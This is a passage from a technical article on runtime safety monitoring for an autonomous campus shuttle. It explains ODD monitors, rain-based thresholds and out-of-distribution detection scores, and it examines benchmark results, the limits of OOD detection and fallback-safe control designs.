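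The usable domain is therefore smaller than the verified one. On an afternoon with steady rain of 5 mm/h, the shuttle stays parked even though the team has shown that it works in those conditions. The team has several ways to recover some of the loss:

- **More bays.** With four bays, the longest drive takes 1.5 minutes and the threshold rises to 5 mm/h.
- **A forecast.** The monitor could add four minutes of the current rate of increase to the latest reading, and act when the total reaches 7.5. The shuttle could then run in steady rain of 5 mm/h. But if that rain starts to increase by 1 mm/h per minute, the shuttle reaches the bay at 9 mm/h.
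- **Evidence for the last drive.** The team could verify the detector up to 11.5 mm/h only for the trip to the bay, and act at 7.5. This moves both limits up, but the usable domain is still smaller than the verified one.

Slowing to 15 km/h lets the shuttle stop within about 7 metres, which makes detection easier, but the drive to the bay then takes up to 4.8 minutes. If the verified limit stays at 7.5 mm/h, the threshold falls to 1.7 mm/h.

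The margin also depends on the assumed rate of increase. If rain intensifies faster than about 1.9 mm/h per minute, even a threshold of zero gives too little warning, so a sudden cloudburst will catch the shuttle between bays. Weather radar could give an earlier warning.

Some exits give no warning. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose perception system, running at 10 frames a second, stops registering an object. If the monitor detects this too late, even full braking may not prevent a collision. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 8.3 metres in each second of delay, so it should brake immediately if a camera is blocked.

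### Flicker and the risk of stopping

Near a threshold, a monitor's output can keep changing. If the readings alternate between 3.4 and 3.6 mm/h, the shuttle might pull into a bay, set off, and pull in again.

The rain gauge can cause the same effect. Many gauges have a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. In drizzle of 1 mm/h, the bucket tips once every 12 minutes. The one-minute average is then zero for 11 minutes and 12 mm/h for the twelfth, which would take the shuttle out of service five times an hour. The team needs a gauge that can measure light rain over a single minute.

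Waiting for several high readings would reduce false alarms, but it uses up the margin. If the monitor needs three in a row, detection takes two minutes longer and the threshold drops to 1.5 mm/h. It is better to use different rules for stopping and resuming. One high reading is enough to end the trip, and the shuttle resumes only after, say, ten minutes below 2.5 mm/h. This reduces service somewhat but doesn't delay the response.

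Stopping has its own risks. If the shuttle stops in its lane just after a bend, cyclists have to swerve round it, van drivers overtake it near a crossing, and passengers may step out into the road. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which the timing of the minimal risk manoeuvre and the method of stopping affected safety after a fault. The team therefore needs a different response for each kind of exit from the domain.

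| Exit | Warning time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nightfall | Known in advance from the clock | Schedule the last trip before the light reaches 2,000 lux |
| Rising rain | Minutes | Drive to the next bay |
| Dirty lens | Minutes or hours | Slow down and return for cleaning |
| Horse on the loop | Seconds | Stop well short and wait |
| Blocked camera | None | Brake at once, even in the lane |

The same reasoning applies to a component that has a substitute. Torens and colleagues describe work by He, Schumann and colleagues on a system that steers an aircraft along a centreline using camera images. When a monitor detects degraded performance, the system switches to another network or a conventional controller, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop.

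False alarms matter more when the response is to stop in the lane. If a wet leaf on the lens halts the shuttle between bays twice a week, the shuttle will stop in the path of cyclists about 100 times a year while conditions are still within the domain. The operators may then loosen the camera check, which would also delay the response to a real camera failure.

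## How out-of-distribution detectors work and where to set the threshold

A domain monitor checks only the attributes the team wrote down. An OOD detector works on the camera frame, or on what the network computes from it, so it may catch a condition that no attribute names, such as the painted figures on the wall. Cheng and colleagues note that developers of complex systems often formalise only part of the ODD and leave the rest implicit in the data they collect. An OOD detector uses those data as its reference.

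A team usually builds a detector by fitting a score *S(x)* to the training data so that similar images, called familiar here, get high values, and then choosing a threshold λ using other familiar images. In service, the detector accepts a frame if *S(x)* ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. Most published detectors work on a trained network without retraining it, so the network's own accuracy stays the same.

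### Six scores on the same two frames

Suppose a small network classifies each frame as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "empty road". Its second-to-last layer turns the frame into two numbers, called features (a real network has hundreds or more). Its last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Frame A shows a student on a crossing at noon, and frame B shows a student in glare on a wet road.

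| | Features | Logits (pedestrian, cyclist, empty road) |
|---|---|---|
| Frame A | (1, 1) | (10, 2, 1) |
| Frame B | (1, −1) | (5, −3, −4) |

The oldest common score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. The softmax function turns the logits *fᵢ* into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

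max softmax = max over *i* of exp(*fᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*)

The maximum softmax probability detector assumes that a network is less confident about unfamiliar images. But a familiar frame and an unfamiliar one can both score 0.9995 if the differences between their logits are the same, because the softmax depends only on those differences. High confidence on strange inputs is common. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. When Cheng and colleagues showed such a network 10,000 pictures of clothing, about 4,000 scored at least 0.95. The score can still be useful, because real digits usually score even higher.

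The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits. In Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, it is

E(x) = −T · ln Σᵢ exp(*fᵢ*/T)

where the temperature T is usually 1. Familiar images should have low energy, so detectors use −E, which is 10.0 for frame A and 5.0 for frame B. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images. But the usual training loss also depends only on the differences between logits, so it would be the same for frames A and B if both had the same label. The gap in level is a tendency that networks often show, and training does not enforce it.

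The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a frame's features *z* lie from the centre of the nearest class, as *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied it:

M(x) = min over classes *c* of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class *c*, and Σ describes how the features vary together. The method assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed and that all classes share the same Σ. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains sharing Σ as a way to cope with having too few examples per class.

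Suppose both features average 0 over the pedestrian images, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the other classes are further away. Each feature of each frame is then one standard deviation from the average, so a check on single features would pass both frames. The Mahalanobis distance includes the correlation:

- Frame A: (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.81) = 1.05
- Frame B: (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.81) = 20

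Frame B stands out because its features have opposite signs, which is rare in the training data.

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales each feature vector to length 1, stores those of the training images, and uses the distance from a new image to its *k*-th nearest stored neighbour as the score. If the training vectors before rescaling are (2, 1.5), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, −1), and *k* is 2, the score is 0.14 for frame A and 1.41 for frame B. The method assumes that images close together in feature space are alike in the ways that matter, and storing the vectors takes memory.

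Cheng and colleagues also describe a method from 2018 that records which features are "on" (above zero) for each training image. Frame A has the pattern on-on, like two of the stored vectors. Frame B has the pattern on-off, which none of the stored vectors has, so the detector rejects it. With many features, almost every new image would have a new pattern, so the method can accept patterns that differ from a stored one in up to a set number of features.

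The last kind of score uses a generative model, which learns to produce images like those in the training data. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, added a second output to a network so that it also rebuilds its input image. They assume that it rebuilds unfamiliar images less well, and measure the quality in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. An MSE of 0.01 for frame A would give 20 dB, and 0.04 for frame B would give 14 dB. A smooth grey frame taken in fog might be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no fog.

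A generative model can also directly estimate the probability density *p(x)*, on which the definition of an OOD input rests. Liu and colleagues rejected these estimates as a score because earlier research had found them unreliable for OOD detection.

| Score | Frame A | Frame B | Familiar images score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | High |
| Negative energy | 10.0 | 5.0 | High |
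| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | 1.05 | 20 | Low |
| Distance to second neighbour | 0.14 | 1.41 | Low |
| Activation pattern | Seen before | New | Not a number |
| Reconstruction quality | 20 dB | 14 dB | High |

A team negates the two distances to fit the rule *S(x)* ≥ λ. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the scores work, so they don't show which score is best.

### What the two standard measures mean

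The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts, not a false alarm. A false alarm in the shuttle is a familiar frame that the detector rejects, and FPR95 fixes the rate of those at 5%.

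The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. If four familiar images score 9, 8, 7 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 3, the familiar image scores higher in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Higher is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

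The two measures can rank detectors differently. On a test with texture images, Liu and colleagues found that energy had a better FPR95 than softmax (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%).

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches. Two of their tests had an AUROC of 95%, but the precision-recall area was 97% in the test where 67% of the inputs were unfamiliar and 60% in the test where 11% were. The tests used different data, one with photographs and one with product reviews, but much of the gap comes from the lower share of unfamiliar inputs. On a campus, far fewer than 11% of inputs would be unfamiliar.

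### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Most image benchmarks use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the familiar data. They call an unfamiliar test set "near" if it contains things that look similar to those in ImageNet, and "far" if it is obviously different. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks. The table gives the FPR95 of the best detector for each test set on two of these networks, the older ResNet-50 and the much larger EVA02-L.

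| Test set | Similarity to ImageNet | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Obviously different | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Obviously different | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Similar | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Similar | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Very similar | 80.2% | 65.0% |

For the last set, which is new, annotators searched ImageNet's validation images for objects that belong to none of the 1,000 categories. They found 655 such images, including one of a Denison barb, a kind of fish, labelled "electric ray". The people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled these images, so the set is hard. Because it is also small, its results are uncertain by up to 3.9 percentage points either way, far less than the gap between them and the results on the other sets.

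The figures are optimistic in one respect, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector after seeing the results. A team has to choose beforehand, and the choice matters. On the new set, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 66.7% with EVA02-L but 93.0% with DINOv3, another large network. Rescaling the features to length 1, as Müller and Hein proposed in 2025, and measuring a relative distance cut the DINOv3 figure to 64.4%.

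The figures are pessimistic in another respect, because some test sets contain ImageNet objects by mistake, and correctly accepting them counts as an error. For EVA02-L, the best FPR95 on a set of species photographs fell from 40.2% to 15.1% on a sample from which annotators had removed such images.

The same pattern appears in detectors that compare an image with the names of the known categories and with a list of names for other things. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 18.2% on textures and 60.9% on NINCO. For the new set, Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model generate about 19,600 names of things that resemble the known categories, and the best network had an FPR95 of 51.3%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, its FPR95 fell to 6.0%. But a shuttle team that could list the unfamiliar things in advance could add them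 to the training data or the domain definition.

Training on examples of unfamiliar images can greatly improve detection. Liu and colleagues retrained a network with a large collection of miscellaneous web images as outliers, and its average FPR95 over six test sets fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. The test sets contained textures, scenes and house numbers, which are obviously different from the familiar data, small photographs of ten kinds of object such as animals and vehicles. The gain may be smaller in service if the unfamiliar images resemble neither the training outliers nor these test images.

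Higher classification accuracy does not reliably improve out-of-distribution detection either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly. The type of test set accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of detector and training method for another 21%. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that no detector is best everywhere. For networks with elaborate training, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, which were more stable.

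Most of these test sets contain new kinds of object, whereas much of the shuttle's trouble comes from familiar objects in unusual conditions, such as a student in glare. Krumpl and colleagues included synthetic images that test for weaknesses such as sensor failures, but the team would still have to measure the detector on the shuttle's own glare, fog and dirty-lens frames before relying on these percentages.

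### Where to set the threshold

Benchmarks use a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. That would be a poor setting for the shuttle, whose camera takes 10 frames a second. Rejecting 5% of familiar frames would give one false alarm every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour.

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames, slightly better than the best result on OpenImage-O. Out of 10,000 frames, it then rejects about 500 familiar ones and, on average, 0.95 unfamiliar ones, so about 1 alarm in 530 is real. If the unfamiliar frames were as hard to detect as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the detector would catch only 35% of them, and about 1 alarm in 1,400 would be real.

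Unfamiliar frames also come in groups. If a strange scene stays in view for five seconds, it fills 50 frames, so a rate of 1 unfamiliar frame in 10,000 means one such scene every 14 hours of driving. Operators would see about 25,000 false alarms between scenes.

Lowering the threshold makes the detector reject fewer familiar frames but miss more unfamiliar ones. The table assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames at the 5% setting. This corresponds to an AUROC of 99%.

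| Familiar frames rejected | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar frames caught | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 95% | 1 in 530 |
| 1% | 360 | 83% | 1 in 120 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 58% | 1 in 18 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 33% | 1 in 4 |

Even a detector that does very well on benchmarks misses two-thirds of the unfamiliar frames when the team sets the threshold to allow only a few false alarms an hour. That is still too many for the vehicle to stop in its lane each time, so slowing down or notifying a remote operator would be a more proportionate response to a single alarm.

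The right threshold depends on what share of frames are unfamiliar, which Krumpl and colleagues treat as unknown. The team can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary driving, but estimating how many unfamiliar frames the detector catches requires examples of them. The team can't collect a representative sample because unfamiliar frames include things nobody has thought of.

Estimating a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of familiar data. At the 0.01% setting, a million frames contain only about 100 rejections. A million frames is only 28 hours of driving, and as with the miss rate, the recordings have to come from many different days.

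The false-alarm rate, like the miss rate, depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose 5% of the frames used to set the threshold show rain, and the detector rejects 4% of dry frames and 24% of rainy ones. The average is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%, as intended. But during a rainy hour the detector raises 8,640 false alarms, even though rain is inside the domain. The team could switch to a looser threshold whenever the gauge detects rain, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar frames in rain.

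### Smoothing over several frames

Raising an alarm only after three rejections in a row reduces false alarms. If false rejections are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls from 5% for each frame to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, for any three consecutive frames. That leaves about 4.5 false alarms an hour instead of 1,800. It also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 1.7 metres at 30 km/h.

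False rejections are rarely independent, though. A patch of deep shade, for example, might make the detector reject familiar frames for a full second, or ten frames in a row. If the 1,800 rejected frames consist of 180 such bursts, the rule removes none of the bursts, but it does reduce the number of alarms from 1,800 to 180.

Averaging the scores has the same limitation. The average of *n* scores, each with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the others, has the standard deviation

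σ · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If frames are independent, averaging the scores from four of them halves the spread, and the detector in the bell-curve example would catch 99.8% of unfamiliar frames at the 0.01% setting instead of 33%. If the correlation between frames is 0.9, the spread shrinks by only 4%, and the detector would catch 38%. Correlation falls as frames get further apart, so a useful average has to span enough time for the scene to change.

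Sämann and Gross tested averaging scores over several frames of simulated driving images. They trained their network on 2,392 images of dawn, then tested it on 1,775 other dawn images and 13,921 images of other weather, seasons and times of day. Single dawn frames mostly scored between 18 and 22 dB and the others between 13 and 20 dB, so the two groups overlapped. Averages over 50 frames separated them completely.

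However, the test contains only about 35 separate groups of 50 dawn images. Even if the groups were independent, no false alarms in 35 groups would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 8% per group. The simulated camera took 5 images a second, or 360 groups an hour, so the true rate could be as high as about 30 false alarms an hour.

At 5 images a second, collecting fifty images takes 10 seconds, and the shuttle travels 83 metres in that time. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the delay. At 10 images a second, the shuttle would need 5 seconds and 42 metres. This assumes that frames closer together carry as much new information, which is doubtful because successive frames are correlated.

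A delay of 5 or 10 seconds hardly matters for thickening fog or a lens slowly getting dirty. But a person carrying a mattress who steps into the road 25 metres ahead is only three seconds away at 30 km/h. For such cases the team has to let the system act on a few frames, which raises the rate of false alarms.

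## Why out-of-distribution detection is a weak way to enforce the domain

Even an OOD detector with no false alarms or delays would not keep the shuttle inside its ODD. The OOD score measures how closely a frame resembles the training images, whereas the ODD lists conditions such as rain and position. Safety depends on a third property, whether the pedestrian detector's output is correct.

### Where resemblance, conditions and correctness disagree

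Suppose the university paints its crossings bright green one weekend. On Monday, frames of the crossings look unlike the training images, so the OOD detector rejects them. The shuttle is still inside its ODD, which doesn't mention crossing colour, and the pedestrian detector may work as well on green paint as on grey asphalt. In that case, the rejections take the shuttle out of service for a day without preventing an accident.

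An OOD detector can also miss an exit from the domain. The shuttle's domain limits rain to 7.5 mm/h, but frames recorded at 9 mm/h look much like those recorded at 7 mm/h, so the detector accepts them. The shuttle should use the rain gauge to detect this exit.

Training data can also contain conditions that the domain excludes. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the ODD of a landing system and found that 7,868 of them, or 64%, were inside it. They removed the rest before training. An OOD detector fitted to the whole set would have treated the other 36% as familiar.

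The pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall shows a third kind of disagreement. The OOD detector correctly accepts the frame because it is familiar, but the pedestrian detector misses the person.

Hodge and colleagues note that some researchers treat an OOD detector's accuracy as a measure of how safely a system will operate. They point out that a system may handle an unfamiliar input safely, although its developers have no evidence to guarantee this.

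The cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also affects how well a detector appears to work. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of photographs in steps. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness rose. After the first step the photographs were visibly different, but the network still got four out of five right. Rejecting the photographs from that step counts as a correct detection if researchers label them OOD, and as a false alarm if they don't.

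### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues propose a target that needs no such cutoff. Let *f(x)* be the network's output for an input *x*, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The network's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Out-of-model-scope detection is the task of rejecting every input the network would get wrong and accepting every input it would get right. These inputs differ between networks and change when the team retrains. Guérin and colleagues argue that out-of-model-scope detection is the real purpose of a run-time monitor, and that researchers adopted out-of-distribution detection as a substitute because networks usually do worse on data unlike their training data.

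They tested how good the substitute is with three collections of familiar images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets, making 27 in all:

- three sets of images from categories the network had not been trained on;
- three sets of familiar images that they had brightened, blurred or pixelated;
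- three sets of adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make the network fail.

With two networks, this gave 54 tests. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They counted how many of the network's errors the detector rejected.

For new categories, the median recall was below 93%, so in most of those tests a perfect out-of-distribution detector let through more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for changed conditions and adversarial images, and the detector also rejected many correct outputs in those two groups. It could not reject correct outputs for new categories, because a network has no correct answer for an object outside its list of categories.

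These recall figures depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a test has 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from new categories, a network that gets 6.3% of the familiar ones wrong makes 63 errors on them and 1,000 on the new ones. A perfect OOD detector then catches 1,000 of the 1,063 errors, or 94%. If only 1 image in 100 is from a new category, the same detector catches 14% of the errors, because most of them are on familiar images.

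The shuttle is closer to the second case. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 10,000 in familiar encounters and half the people in unfamiliar ones. That gives about 1.5 misses per 10,000 encounters. A perfect OOD detector would prevent only a third of them, because the rest occur in familiar encounters.

### Features that a painting shares with a person

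An OOD detector may not catch the painted figures beside the shuttle's route. Training a network to separate "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" does not require it to separate a person from a picture of one. If the person and the picture produce the same features, no score calculated from those features can distinguish them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks with images of dogs, which it had never seen. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

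Li and colleagues then looked for the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier, which separates the features with a flat boundary, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never gets to train on the unfamiliar images it will face. Even so, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder test sets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. A more flexible classifier might find differences that the linear one missed, so the true limit may be somewhat better than their estimate.

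Scores based on the network's confidence have a different problem. They measure how uncertain the network is about which label to give, which Li and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. A student pushing a bicycle past the shuttle might get 50% for "pedestrian" and 50% for "cyclist". A detector that uses the maximum softmax probability would reject the frame, even though such students are common in the training data and the shuttle brakes for either label. The same detector would accept the painted figure, which might get 99% for "pedestrian".

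Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to these scores will fix the mismatch. They also examined combined scores, training on outliers, an added "unseen" category, ensembles of networks, and larger models with more data, and found that none of these addresses the question of whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A network trained on broader data may have learned the missing features, but even on a large network, the best detector Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted most of the very similar images. Hodge and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a gap between meaning and features, since objects with different meanings may share a texture or shape. They list detecting unfamiliar inputs that look similar to familiar ones as an open problem. They also cite work by Fort and colleagues in which a model trained on images with text exceeded 90% on similar-looking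 categories, but the model used the names of the unfamiliar categories, which the shuttle's team would not have.

### Rankings that change with the test

Testing many detectors and installing the best may not solve these problems, because the best detector can depend on what it is tested for. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in pairs across the 54 tests, first by how well each separated familiar from unfamiliar images and then by how well each caught the network's errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and rejects anything beyond them, clearly caught the largest share of errors. The comparison on unfamiliar images did not show this advantage.

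Li and colleagues found that only some directions in the feature space help to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and that the useful directions differ between test sets. Choosing the best directions for each set, using the unfamiliar images themselves, raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most on one set of new objects made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. Tuning the shuttle's detector on frames of fog could therefore make it worse at detecting a mural.

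Hodge and colleagues report that Averly and Chao later compared five kinds of score on both changed conditions and new categories. The maximum softmax probability did best overall, but no score was best everywhere, which Krumpl and colleagues also found.

### Generative models that prefer unfamiliar images

In principle, the team could train a generative model only to reproduce the distribution of the training images, then reject any frame to which it assigns a low probability density. This avoids relying on features learned for another task, but Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2018 and 2019 in which such models gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

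A biased coin shows how this can happen even when the model is exact. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 100 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 70 heads. Yet 100 tosses will almost always give roughly 70 heads, because there are so many such sequences. A detector that accepts the most probable sequences would therefore accept 100 heads in a row, even though that result is extremely unusual. Similarly, a flat grey frame can have a higher density than any real photograph of the campus.

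In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to the design of normalising flows, a family of generative models. Several groups have tried to fix it by replacing the raw likelihood with other scores. Li and colleagues also examined newer diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and still judged generative approaches poorly suited to principled detection.

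Scores that measure how well a model reconstructs an image don't use the likelihood, so this failure doesn't directly apply to them. However, a simple unfamiliar image can still score well.

### Proofs that detection can be impossible

In 2022 Fang and co-authors proved that no algorithm can learn OOD detection in several general settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, restate the problem. An algorithm receives examples from a familiar distribution but none from the unfamiliar one. In service, a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, and the risk of a detector *h* is

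R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

Here R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable if, given enough familiar examples, the algorithm will probably come close to the lowest achievable risk for every pair of distributions that the developers consider possible.

If in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap, some detection errors are unavoidable. Detection can also fail when they don't overlap, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. Suppose a team training a pedestrian detector has no frames with the sun between 25 and 30 degrees above the horizon. Such frames may be ordinary ones that the team happened not to record, or unfamiliar ones on which the pedestrian detector fails. The training data would be the same either way, so whether an out-of-distribution detector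 accepts or rejects these frames, it would be wrong in one of the two cases.

Fang and co-authors had shown this for detectors chosen from a limited family. Garov and Chaudhuri removed that restriction and showed that the problem remains even when the algorithm can use as many examples as it needs, which disproved a conjecture in the earlier work. They also found conditions under which detection is possible.

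| Assumption about the two distributions | Can an algorithm learn to detect? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No |
| A fixed minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, with two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes, but nobody can fix the number of examples in advance |

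In the second and third rows, developers can fix the number of examples in advance only if they can also limit the size of the familiar region.

The second row corresponds to a nearest-neighbour detector with a distance threshold τ. If every unfamiliar frame is more than τ from every familiar one, then any frame within τ of a training frame must be familiar. The detector accepts those frames and rejects the rest. Under this assumption, it never accepts an unfamiliar frame, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

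The limits in an ODD don't create the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that out-of-distribution detection assumes. Rain of 7.4 mm/h is inside the shuttle's domain and rain of 7.6 mm/h is outside, but there is no gap between the two sets of frames. The method also needs training examples throughout the familiar region. Dividing each of two attributes into ten steps would give the team 100 cells to fill, and seven attributes would give 10 million. A network's features have far more dimensions, although real images occupy only a small part of that space.

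The impossibility theorems do not rule out a useful detector for a particular campus. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) acknowledge that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. A team that relies on such a property for safety would have to show that its own frames have it, but the team has no sample of the unfamiliar frames.

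### Targeting the errors instead

The most direct response to these problems is to use the same detectors to catch model errors instead of OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues point out that most OOD methods can do this without modification. Developers can test such a monitor by running the network on labelled images they already have and counting how many wrong outputs the monitor rejects. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in these tests.

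The change of target also affects how developers fit the monitor. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images belong in the monitor's reference data if the goal is to recognise familiar images, but not if the goal is to catch errors. When they removed such images, the Outside-the-Box monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, a small but statistically clear gain, and its precision stayed at about 68%.

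A good network makes few errors. At 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, the shuttle's team would find about three misses in 30,000, too few to measure what share a monitor catches. The team could stage difficult scenes to produce more misses, but the result would then apply only to the staged scenes.

Most of these monitors also depend on the network they check. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which use the network's own features or outputs, from wrappers, which run a second algorithm around it. A filter needs little extra computation, but its performance depends on the network's. If glare removes a pedestrian from the features, the score calculated from those features may be similar to the score for an ordinary empty road. A wrapper with its own training can avoid some of this dependence, but it is a second learned component and needs its own evidence that it works.

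### Tying the alarm to a fallback

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, accept that the OOD score is unreliable and design the rest of the system around it. MPC, or model predictive control, is a method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. Their design works as follows:

1. The developers set a bound on the perception error that the controller can tolerate, such as a position that is wrong by 1.3 metres.
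2. At every step the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback uses only instruments that still work when the camera system fails, and it ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safely. Both plans begin with the same action, so the vehicle can still switch to the fallback one step later.
3. The developers run the vehicle in the new conditions with the true position known. For each run in which the error exceeds the bound, they record the OOD score at the moment this first happens.
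4. They set the alarm threshold so that most of those recorded scores would have triggered it.

The second step matters because a fallback can be dangerous too. In one simulation, a drone had to land if it lost its vision, but a busy road lay below part of its route. The controller slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only once it had found a plan that would let it land on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after the fault, landed the drone on the road.

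The threshold in the fourth step comes with a guarantee. With *m* recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, the probability that the monitor misses a fault is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the faults recorded in the trial runs and those in service. If the team has 99 recorded faults and chooses δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds the fifth-lowest recorded one. Provided that the faults in service are like those in the trials, at most 6% of them go undetected. The guarantee does not require a good OOD score. A poor score makes the system raise more false alarms, but the bound on missed faults still holds.

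Sinha and colleagues tested the design on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and exposed it to rain, snow and other times of day. The OOD score was the error of a model that rebuilds its input image, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every risk level, and the alarm gave almost no false alarms even at a risk level of 5%. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

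This is the strongest case for using an OOD score in a safety function, but it has conditions. The number of recorded faults must exceed 1/δ − 1, so a 1-in-10,000 risk of missing a fault would require at least 10,000 recorded faults. The TV term is zero only if the trial runs match the service conditions. If the team calibrated in rain and the first snow fell in service, nobody could usefully estimate that term. The system also can't return to normal operation after an alarm.

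The design works better for an aircraft whose position estimate drifts than for a shuttle that misses a pedestrian. The aircraft can stop safely even if its position is uncertain. Braking helps the shuttle only if the alarm sounds while the unseen person is still more than 20 metres away. At 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting 99 misses would take about a million encounters, or more than five years at 500 a day, so the team would have to provoke misses with dummies in bad conditions.

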